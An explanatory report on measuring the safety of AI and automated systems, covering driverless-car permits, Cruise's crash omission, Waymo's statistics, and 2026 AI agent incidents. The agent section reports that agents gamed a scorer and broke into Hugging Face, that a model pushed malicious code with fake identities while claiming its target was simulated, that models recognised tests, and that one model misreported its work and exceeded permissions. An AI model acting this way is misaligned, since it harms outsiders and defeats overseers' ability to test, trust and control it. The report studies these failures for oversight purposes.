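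The Kenyan trial was much faster. PATH (2025), the health organisation that sponsored it, announced it in March 2025, and the results came out in the summer of 2026. Even so, OpenAI had released stronger models than GPT-4o before the trial enrolled its last patient, and Agweyu and colleagues call their result a "temporal benchmark" rather than a fixed estimate of what AI can do.

Hospitals could shorten the wait by keeping a trial's systems in place. They could run each new version on recent cases without using the results in patient care, to catch obvious faults, and then randomise patients between the old version and the new one. Sweden's image archive already assigns mammograms to groups automatically, so adding another comparison should be fairly inexpensive. Researchers would still have to wait two years to count the interval cancers.

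## Driverless cars: permits granted in stages

By June 2026 Waymo's driverless taxis had covered about 271 million miles. The company calculated that they had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance. The trips were not randomised, as the trials in Sweden and Kenya were, so the result depends on how well Waymo's researchers chose the human drivers for comparison. California, which lets companies expand in stages, banned Waymo from its freeways that November because its cars kept entering construction zones. Three years earlier the state had suspended the permits of a rival, Cruise, which had not told officials that one of its cars had dragged an injured woman along the road.

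### The permit stages

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted its current rules in April 2026. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it applies to run a commercial service:

| Permit | Who is at the wheel | What the company needs first |
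|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | A trained driver, ready to take over | A safety case, and test drivers with good records |
| Driverless testing | Nobody | 50,000 miles of testing with a driver, and a safety case |
| Deployment | Nobody | 50,000 miles of driverless testing, a safety case and a year of operating data |

Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles at each stage. A draft of California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system does not pose "an unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury. The OECD's principles are just as vague about "unreasonable" risks, but in California an official has to decide which risks are unreasonable and can refuse the permit.

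Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the operating data include test miles, crash reports, sudden braking and occasions when a car got stuck. Once the service is running, the company must keep reporting crashes, and must report its mileage and immobilised cars every quarter. Since July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless car break a traffic law, and according to Inside Global Tech, the company has 72 hours to respond. The company needs separate permission to charge passengers from the California Public Utilities Commission, which collects its own data on trips and passenger safety.

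A company must update its safety case and test for another 25,000 miles before it expands to a different type of road or a new area, or raises its cars' top speed by more than 15 miles per hour.

These distances are so short that the mileage rules can screen out only very bad systems. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers in the cities where it operates are in about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, or 0.19 per 50,000. A system five times as dangerous would have about a 39% chance of completing 50,000 miles without an injury crash, and a 62% chance of completing 25,000. Sudden braking is much more common than injury, so 50,000 miles can reveal something about how often a car brakes suddenly, but that is only a proxy for how often it would injure people. Most of the evidence that a car is safe enough therefore has to come from the safety case, which the company writes.

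### What Cruise left out

In August 2023 the utilities commission allowed Waymo and Cruise, which was owned by General Motors, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the company agreed to the DMV's request to halve its fleet.

On the night of 2 October, a human-driven car hit a woman crossing a street in the city and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked hard but ran her over before stopping. The Cruise car's software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

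Cruise staff met officials the next day. The DMV later said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that nobody from Cruise mentioned the second movement. The DMV heard about the dragging from another government agency and did not receive the full video until ten days after the meeting. Cruise disputed this and said it had shown the whole recording.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that internet problems might have stopped some officials from seeing the whole video. But more than 100 Cruise employees already knew about the dragging, and those in the meetings had planned to let the video "speak for itself". The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not find that staff had intended to deceive them. Later in 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false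 report about the crash and paid a $500,000 fine.

The omission mattered because the dragging was the most informative part of the crash. Another driver had caused the first impact, and a careful human driver in the Cruise car's position might have hit the woman too. But the dragging resulted from a software error, and every car in the fleet ran the same software. Officials who knew only about the first impact might reasonably have let the service continue.

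In September 2023, Cruise also reported a low collision rate, 65% below that of human ride-hail drivers, over its first million driverless miles. That figure may well have been right, but an average could not show how a car would behave with someone underneath it.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment, citing the danger and the misrepresentation. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country, and it never restarted it. General Motors blamed cost and competition when it stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The suspension may not have been the only reason, but by then Cruise had lost more than a year while Waymo expanded.

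In a scheme like California's, most of the evidence for moving to the next stage comes from the company that wants to expand. The current rules give officials more ways to check that evidence. The California DMV can demand video, software versions and a full account of an incident, start an inquiry after a credible report from the public, and suspend a permit immediately if a company misrepresents safety information. The requirement that cars record at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision would not have helped much with Cruise, because the dragging happened after the collision.

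### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo's own researchers produced the 82% figure. They take the company's crashes from reports it has to file with the federal road-safety regulator, and count any crash in which somebody was hurt, whoever was to blame. They then divide by the miles its cars drove with nobody at the wheel. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company as saying that this meant 841 fewer injury crashes. If 841 is 82% of the crashes Waymo expected from human drivers, the full comparison is roughly:

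841 / 0.82 ≈ 1,026 crashes expected, against about 185 that happened

The 185 come from a count, but the 1,026 are an estimate. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, explained the method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. They started with police records of crashes in the counties where Waymo operates and official estimates of how far people drive there. They then made several adjustments:

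- They counted the vehicles in each crash. Two human drivers who collide have one crash between them, but each has had an accident, and Waymo counts each of its own cars in the same way.
- They left out freeways, which Waymo's passengers did not yet use.
- They gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, since a mile downtown is riskier than a mile in a quiet suburb.
- They added injury crashes that the police never heard about, which a federal study put at 32% of the total.

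The last adjustment favours Waymo, but without it the reduction would still be about 74%, rather than 82%, because the expected number of crashes would fall from 1,026 to about 698. Chance has a smaller effect. With about 185 crashes, it could plausibly move the result by around three percentage points in either direction.

A more serious objection is that the human average includes drunk drivers, teenagers and people in old cars with poor brakes. Someone choosing between a Waymo and a taxi would want to know how the Waymo compares with a sober professional in a modern car. But to do better than Waymo, that driver would need an injury crash rate per mile less than a fifth of the local average. A 2024 study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than recent human-driven models, many of which had automatic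 braking and similar features. Insurance claims are a useful check because claimants have a strong reason to report an injury, though Waymo employees also worked on this study.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, did a more independent analysis. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), the institute found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million Waymo miles. The reduction is smaller than in Waymo's own analysis, but the two analyses covered different miles and may not have counted the same kinds of crash.

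Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, was sceptical of the IIHS study and noted that data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human crashes. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singled out Austin as an exception, so the average reduction in crashes may not hold in every city. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, called Waymo's results promising but advised caution about the method. She reported that the gap between Waymo and human drivers was even wider for crashes that hurt pedestrians and cyclists.

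This evidence makes it very likely that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the same streets. That would meet the German ethics commission's condition that automated cars cause fewer accidents than people. The claim that Waymo has prevented 841 injury crashes is harder to establish, because it assumes that people would otherwise have driven all 271 million miles. Some passengers would have taken a bus or stayed at home, and the cars drive many miles empty to collect passengers. If people had driven only half the distance, they would have had about 513 injury crashes, and Waymo would have prevented about 328.

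### The freeway ban

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, after years of driving mainly on city streets. By the following autumn, it offered freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

The first sign of trouble came in May 2026, when Waymo paused freeway rides because its cars had problems with construction zones. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a recall report the company filed in June, which lists more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed work zones on freeways. Waymo made changes and resumed freeway rides later in the year.

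On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. A driver's video of this spread widely online.

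The DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its driverless operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the agency was worried about "recurring incursions" despite earlier corrections. Waymo replied that nobody had crashed or been hurt in the Route 101 incident and described the episodes as "largely isolated", but it also paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets.

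According to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026), the ban covers driverless testing as well as the public service. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel, so the DMV has in effect returned freeway driving to the first stage and left the rest of the service alone. This response is more targeted than the suspension of Cruise, and it probably does the public less harm if the cars really are safer on city streets.

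### How a good average can hide a specific fault

Waymo's record and the DMV's decision are compatible. The 82% figure counts only crashes that hurt someone. A car that drives past a line of cones and stops near a road crew is not counted, even if it frightens the crew. Ten injury crashes from the construction-zone fault would have raised Waymo's total from about 185 to 195 and changed the reduction from 82% to 81%.

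The earlier stages could also easily miss the fault. City streets have construction work, but drivers there have more time to react and cars can usually stop safely. Freeway closures are temporary and differ from one another, so a car might cover thousands of miles between difficult ones. During tests with a safety driver, a careful employee would probably take over when the car headed for the cones. That protects the road crew but can leave it unclear what the software would have done next.

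By November, though, Waymo had already tried to correct the fault, which public service had exposed in the spring. The problem was deciding whether the correction had worked well enough, much as Amsterdam had to decide whether it had removed the bias from Smart Check. A low number of incursions over a few months could mean that the software had improved or that the cars had met fewer difficult closures.

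A better measure would be how many closures the cars met and what share they entered. To show with 95% confidence that its cars entered fewer than one in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 closures in a row without a mistake. It could gather some of that evidence in simulation and some with staff at the wheel. The DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the restriction. With a specific limit, such as one in 1,000, Waymo would know what it had to achieve, and the agency would find it harder to give in to pressure or keep changing the requirement.

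The DMV did not have to compare Waymo with human drivers before acting, because its draft definition of an imminent hazard requires only a "substantial likelihood" that a severe injury may occur before officials can finish investigating. People also drive into closed lanes, and if they do so more often than Waymo's cars, the ban could increase the danger by moving passengers into human-driven cars. But most of Waymo's record comes from slower streets, so its average cannot show that its cars are safer on freeways. Because the first correction had failed, a temporary ban seems justified, provided that somebody uses the time to gather the missing evidence.

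### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

Fatal crashes are so rare that even an enormous test may not reveal much about them. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock, researchers at the RAND Corporation, worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were no more deadly than people. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, a probability of 0.0000000109 per mile. The calculation uses the same logic as the rule of three. It finds the distance at which cars exactly as deadly as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of killing nobody:

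(1 − 0.0000000109)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Less serious harms need far fewer miles:

| | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without a single one |
|---|---|---|
| **Deaths** | 1.09 | 275 million |
| **Reported injuries** | 77 | 3.9 million |
| **Reported crashes** | 190 | 1.6 million |

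Waymo's 271 million miles are almost exactly the distance required to assess its death rate, but its cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing a person in another car. That September a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, died after running into the back of a Waymo. The Waymo does not seem to have been at fault in either case. But Kalra and Paddock's benchmark includes deaths regardless of fault, so leaving these two out would make the comparison unfair to human drivers.

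With two deaths, the distance needed rises to about 578 million miles. At the average human rate, about three people would have died over the distance Waymo has driven, so two deaths, or even none, would be weak evidence that its cars are less deadly. The national rate is also a rough comparison for Waymo, because it includes rural roads and many more freeway miles.

The distance driverless cars must cover to show that they are less deadly than human drivers depends heavily on how much safer they are. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a company would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of confirming a 20% reduction in deaths. If Waymo's cars instead cut deaths by 80%, about as much as they seem to cut injury crashes, 578 million miles would give an 87% chance of showing that they were less deadly. Waymo covered about 144 million miles in the nine months to June 2026, so it could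 reach 578 million in 2028, or earlier if its fleet keeps growing.

The calculation is also valid only if every mile tests the same system. Waymo has changed its software, added vehicles and moved into new cities while accumulating its 271 million miles, and early miles on quiet streets in Phoenix are weak evidence of how the cars will drive on a freeway in Miami. When changes improve the software, the old record understates its safety, but an update can also introduce a fault that the earlier miles could not have revealed.

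The evidence is good enough to assess ordinary injury crashes on the streets where Waymo has driven most. The evidence on serious injuries is encouraging but less certain, because there are far fewer such crashes. Potter reports that Waymo puts the reduction in serious crashes at 95%. It is too early to judge the effect on deaths, or on injuries on freeways, where the cars have driven less and crashes happen at higher speeds.

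Crash rates also leave out some harms. A car that blocks an ambulance may contribute to a death without touching anyone. Because the cars share software, many can fail at once. During a power cut across much of San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped at dead traffic lights across the city and held up other traffic. The new quarterly reports on immobilised cars should show how often cars get stuck, but the state would have to match them with ambulance and fire crews' records to find out whether anyone was hurt as a result.

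## AI agents in 2026: tests that were not contained

California could keep Waymo's cars off freeways while the company worked on a fault. In 2026, testers found it harder to enforce limits on AI agents, systems that carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. In July, agents in an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The same month, an Anthropic model in a British government test tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. Simulated tests avoid that danger, but newer models often suspect they are being tested, so their good behaviour is weaker evidence of how they would behave in real use. OpenAI still cancelled a model's release in September because of test results.

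### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its agents on cybersecurity tasks, each in its own sandbox, a computing environment cut off from other systems (unrelated to regulatory sandboxes like Utah's). In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) summarises what he and two investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, found. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Judging by their written reasoning, they mostly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

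The test also failed to measure what OpenAI wanted to know, because many agents tried to fool the scorer instead of solving their tasks. The 1,200 agents were supposed to produce independent results, but within hours hundreds of them were using one agent's method of attack.

The attack harmed Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. It is hard to judge how much, because the investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the break-in. The agreement also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, a question now before the courts. The Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026) that California considers the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

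OpenAI has since disclosed that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, which may help California. Either staff knew about this at the time and had two months' warning, or they discovered it only when they searched old records after the attack, having missed the warning because their monitoring was poor. The investigators could not determine which, because almost all their data came from one week in July.

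### A British test with the internet switched on

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. In July it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models, which had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in ten of those runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35.

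In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of lasting damage, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. The maintainer did unpaid safety work without knowing about the experiment, whereas patients in the later Kenyan trial could decline to take part.

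The runs were not fully independent here either. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts for others attempting the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. The nine runs are therefore weaker evidence than nine separate cases would be of how often Mythos 5 would do this without help from earlier runs.

The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, because it wanted to see the most the models could do. The agents therefore did not have to escape from anything. The institute had judged this setup acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. Waymo and Doctronic face the same problem whenever they update their software.

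The institute had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, either. It had not thought such instructions clearly necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make them act as people intend. In effect, the testers relied on the models' good conduct where they could have used a technical barrier. Some agents had received faulty instructions that made the challenge seem impossible by legitimate means, but others misbehaved even though they had everything they needed.

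The activity began on 25 July, and a general security alert exposed it on 28 July. Staff then shut down every run within about an hour. The institute now requires testers to justify internet access and is building finer network controls and monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests. The institute also searched about 40,000 records of past tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

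Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because an outside company's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. The limits at Anthropic, OpenAI and UK AISI each failed for a different reason. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) sensibly concludes that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves.

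### Simulating the rest of the world

A hospital can test a model silently because the patient's scan does not depend on what the model predicts. An agent's next step depends on how the world responded to its last one, so testers must either let it act or invent the responses. After the incident, the institute invented them. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, wrote 100 scenarios with an automated system and used another AI model to play the part of the internet. They then measured how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside its task:

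| Model | Runs in which it tried | Main reason for stopping short in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Mythos 5** | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| **Claude Mythos 5.1** | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
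| **Claude Opus 5.5** | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| **GPT-5.5** | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column comes from the models' written reasoning, which may be incomplete or misleading. If it is roughly right, Opus 5.5 scored zero mostly because it rejected the attack as wrong, while GPT-5.5 scored zero mostly because it found the attack too difficult. GPT-5.5 might therefore do worse in a setting where attacks were easier.

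A second experiment supports that suspicion. The researchers took a summary of Mythos 5's work from just before it submitted the malicious code, and had seven models continue from there in a simulation. GPT-5.5 and every other model except Opus 5.5 often continued the attack. Models may be more likely to continue an attack than to start one, but agents often work from summaries of earlier work, so the situation is plausible.

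The researchers also edited the summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. When they made about four such edits and asked Mythos 5 directly, it usually answered correctly that the attack would harm someone and was outside the task. But it attacked in every run they observed, even with 16 edits. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

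Developers in the ACM experiment only answered questions. Here the researchers also observed conduct, and the answers predicted it poorly. Five other models also attacked in situations where they had called the attack harmful, though the result depended partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their conduct.

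Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 used a kind of motivated reasoning. It often justified its actions by claiming that the maintainer was simulated, citing evidence that did not support this. For example, it took a file of instructions for coding agents as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human developers often use such files. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found led to the conclusion that let the model carry on. Such reasoning could also defeat a safeguard, because a monitor that reads it may accept the excuse.

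### When a model suspects a test

Test awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which makes its behaviour in tests a weaker guide to its behaviour in use. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to recognise emissions tests, but a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can distort results in either direction. A model that thinks its surroundings are fake may attack because it believes nobody can get hurt, so the test exaggerates the danger. GPT-6 Astra described its tool results as fabricated in its reasoning in 89% of the simulated runs, which makes its score of 32% hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues left the model out of the second experiment for this reason. A test can also understate the danger, because a model that thinks someone is checking its conduct may behave unusually well.

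The second kind of suspicion is the bigger obstacle to showing that models have improved. Mythos 5 suggested it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs. The newer Anthropic models attacked much less, but they suggested this far more often. Better training may have made them safer, or they may only have become better at spotting the test. Anthropic and the institute disagree about which explanation is right, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

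The problem has since grown. The institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic had rated the model's risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low. In one of the company's tests, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside its sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But Anthropic acknowledged that the model's frequent suspicion that it is being tested makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict, as Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026).

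A test can provide much less evidence when the model suspects that it is being tested. Suppose a model behaves well in all 1,000 runs of a test but has this suspicion in 960 of them. If the suspicion makes no difference to its behaviour, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its rate of misbehaviour at 3/1,000, or 0.3%. If the suspicion might explain the good behaviour, only the other 40 runs count, and the limit rises to 3/40, or 7.5%.

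The true loss is probably smaller than that. A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, and some models raise the same suspicion during real work. If Mythos 5.2 also suspected a test in 96% of its real tasks, its test results would be a much better guide to its normal behaviour. Developers could check this by comparing how often the suspicion appears in tests and in ordinary use. But the institute also found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so a model might suspect a test without showing any sign of it.

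Bad test results are easier to use than good ones. Mythos 5 attacked a real person while claiming that the person was simulated, so it is not very reassuring that a model misbehaved "only because it was a test". Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat misconduct in a simulation as important evidence even if the model noticed the simulation.

### The model that OpenAI did not release

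OpenAI acted on bad results in September. On 28 September, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the company held it back because it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It was also more likely to press ahead without asking permission, she said, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*).

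*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes Jain as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The two standards it fell short of closely resemble the ethics principles of being honest and respecting the limits of what people have authorised. Without tests, nobody would have known how badly the model met them. It would have looked like a better product, and OpenAI could have launched it while keeping both principles in its documents.

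Test results alone might not have stopped the launch either. Without an agreed limit on deception, managers could have weighed the increase against the model's better writing and greater independence. The model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, shows how this can happen. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes pre-release tests in which GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders more often than earlier OpenAI models. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI still launched GPT-6 Astra in early September, only weeks before cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra.

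OpenAI may have had good reasons for that launch. The institute had switched off filters that the public version includes, and the model often recognised the simulation. But the institute can only report what it finds, and OpenAI decides what to do about it. The shelving depended on a test that could reveal the problem, a standard that made the result count as a failure, and managers willing to give up a launch. After a summer of incidents, the managers had more reason than usual to be careful, so they might not apply the same standard in a year with fewer incidents.

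The standard also seems to have depended partly on a comparison with the previous model. That is a reasonable way to catch a decline, but the standard is easier to meet if the previous model did badly. A fixed limit, such as a maximum rate of false reports about completed work, would not depend on the previous model's results.

It is harder to say whether anyone was better off. Users kept GPT-6 Astra, which was more honest than GPT-6.1 Astra on OpenAI's tests but had its own faults. By mid-November, the testing firm Artificial Analysis was already ranking a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Nobody can observe the harm prevented, which is whatever harm GPT-6.1 Astra would have done in those weeks beyond what the older model did.

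Deciding not to release a model also does little to control its use inside the company. Greenblatt attributes most of the attack on Hugging Face to an internal model and only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, so even a perfect rule about public releases would not have prevented it. Jain told reporters that OpenAI also wanted development inside the company to be safe. That requires limits on a model long before anyone considers launching it.

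### What outside assessors may see and publish

OpenAI ran the tests on GPT-6.1 Astra, set the passing standard and announced the result. Outsiders had to rely on what the company chose to publish, as with the White House pledges. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have both let outside assessors work inside their companies.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was an early and narrow example of an independent investigation. Three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to METR's statement in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They received about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the agents' full written reasoning, and took no payment. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where METR's post noted otherwise. The main restriction was that the investigators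 had agreed not to examine a list of questions.

Anthropic gave METR more freedom to investigate its own three incidents. The initial agreement ran for eight weeks and covered records from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic allowed its employees to share confidential information. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), the company went further and gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

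OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Some redactions are necessary, since a full account of an attack could help someone repeat it. Delays may matter more than they seem to, because OpenAI replaces its models so often that a report delayed by two months could describe a model that few people still use.

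Anthropic compared its assessors to the examiners who work inside banks. These assessors should be harder to mislead than the California officials to whom Cruise gave an incomplete account of its crash. But METR can only publish its findings and hope that the company, its customers or a government will act, whereas a bank examiner's regulator can order the bank to change.

METR also wants investigators to be able to look for the causes of misconduct. The Decoder reports that METR has asked for the ability to search training data for similar incidents, and for experiments that remove part of the data to see whether the behaviour changes. An investigator with that access could find out how often OpenAI's agents had used their message boards before July, and whether something in their training had encouraged it.

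## Why harm reduction is hard to measure

An investigator with full access to a company could find out what harm its AI systems did, but not how much more harm they would have done without its principles or its tests. No study seems to have shown that either approach reduced harm across an industry. In the closest measured comparison, from the 1990s, American chemical companies that signed up to a set of safety and environmental principles cut their pollution no faster than those that did not.

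### No view of what would have happened otherwise

Suppose a city's welfare software wrongly refuses 400 people in one year. The city then requires staff to test each new version, and the next year the software wrongly refuses 300. The rule may have prevented 100 refusals, or the supplier may have improved the software for all its customers, so the number would have fallen anyway. Applications may also have risen by half. The city might then have expected 600 wrongful refusals without the rule, so the rule may have prevented 300.

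The city could estimate what would have happened without the rule by looking at similar cities that used the same software without it. But those cities would have to count wrongful refusals in the same way, and many organisations don't look for such errors at all.

### Rare, delayed and diffuse harms

If a prescribing tool causes one death in every 100,000 prescriptions, a hospital that writes 20,000 prescriptions a year with it should expect two deaths in ten years. If a new test halved the risk, the hospital should expect one death in the next ten years, but chance could easily produce that difference. For the same reason, Waymo needs hundreds of millions of miles of driving to measure its cars' effect on deaths.

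Other harms take years to appear. A tutoring program that gives too many hints might raise pupils' marks this term and leave them worse at mathematics three years later. By then the pupils may have changed schools, and the company that made the program will probably have replaced it several times.

A harm can also be too small for each victim to notice. If pricing software raised the price of petrol by one cent a gallon, a driver who bought 500 gallons a year would lose $5. Ten million such drivers would lose $50 million in total, and few would complain.

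Harms to society, such as damage to the news media or to democratic processes, leave few records. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that the companies involved had disclosed to American investors. The disclosures covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society. The researchers think this is partly because harms to society have no single victim who can hold the company to account.

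### Proxies in place of outcomes

A company might report that 95% of its teams completed an ethics assessment this year, up from 40%. That increase doesn't measure whether the assessments prevented harm, and some teams may have copied last year's answers.

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, used a more elaborate proxy. They examined 480 AI incidents for signs that organisations had followed monitoring and reporting rules. Organisations at least partly met the EU AI Act's monitoring requirement in 87.5% of the incidents they detected themselves, compared with 5.3% of those detected by outsiders.

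That is weaker evidence for monitoring than it looks, because the researchers partly judged compliance by how the incident came to light. An organisation whose own monitoring found the problem was therefore almost certain to score well. There were also only 24 such cases, and the sample begins in 2020, four years before the EU adopted the act.

Every case in the sample is an incident, so even a perfect measure of compliance could not show that monitoring prevents incidents. Any that monitoring had prevented would be missing from the data.

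### Careful companies may adopt everything

Self-selection means that organisations choose whether to adopt a safeguard, so those that adopt it may already differ from those that don't. In this invented industry, 100 companies decide whether to adopt AI principles, which have no effect at all:

| | Companies that adopt | Companies that do not | Harms per company each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Careful companies** | 30 | 10 | 2 |
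| **Careless companies** | 10 | 50 | 6 |
| **Average harms** | 3.0 | 5.3 | |

The companies with principles cause 44% less harm on average, but only because more of them were careful to begin with. If the careful companies also ran more pilots, the pilots would look effective too. A researcher could compare careful companies only with each other, but would first have to measure how careful each company was.

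Organisations that monitor their systems may be better run in other ways, a problem Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge. Self-selection can also make a safeguard look worse than it is, because companies with a bad record may have the most to gain from joining a respectable scheme.

### What incident databases count

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor are two of the main public collections of reported AI harms. Both rely heavily on news reports, and neither records how often people use the systems involved. Researchers can use them to learn what can go wrong, but not to work out how often harm occurs.

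Editors at the AI Incident Database combine reports of the same event into one numbered entry. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 148 new entries from May to July 2026, up from 109 in the previous three months. Some of the new entries describe much older events, including a wrongful arrest in 2021, so the increase of more than a third may not mean that incidents became more frequent.

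Atherton, who edits the database, warns that clusters of entries partly reflect what the editors chose to research. Reports of fake videos around Kosovo's election led him to search the country's local news for earlier cases. At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Counting entries per person would make Kosovo look like one of the countries that AI harms most.

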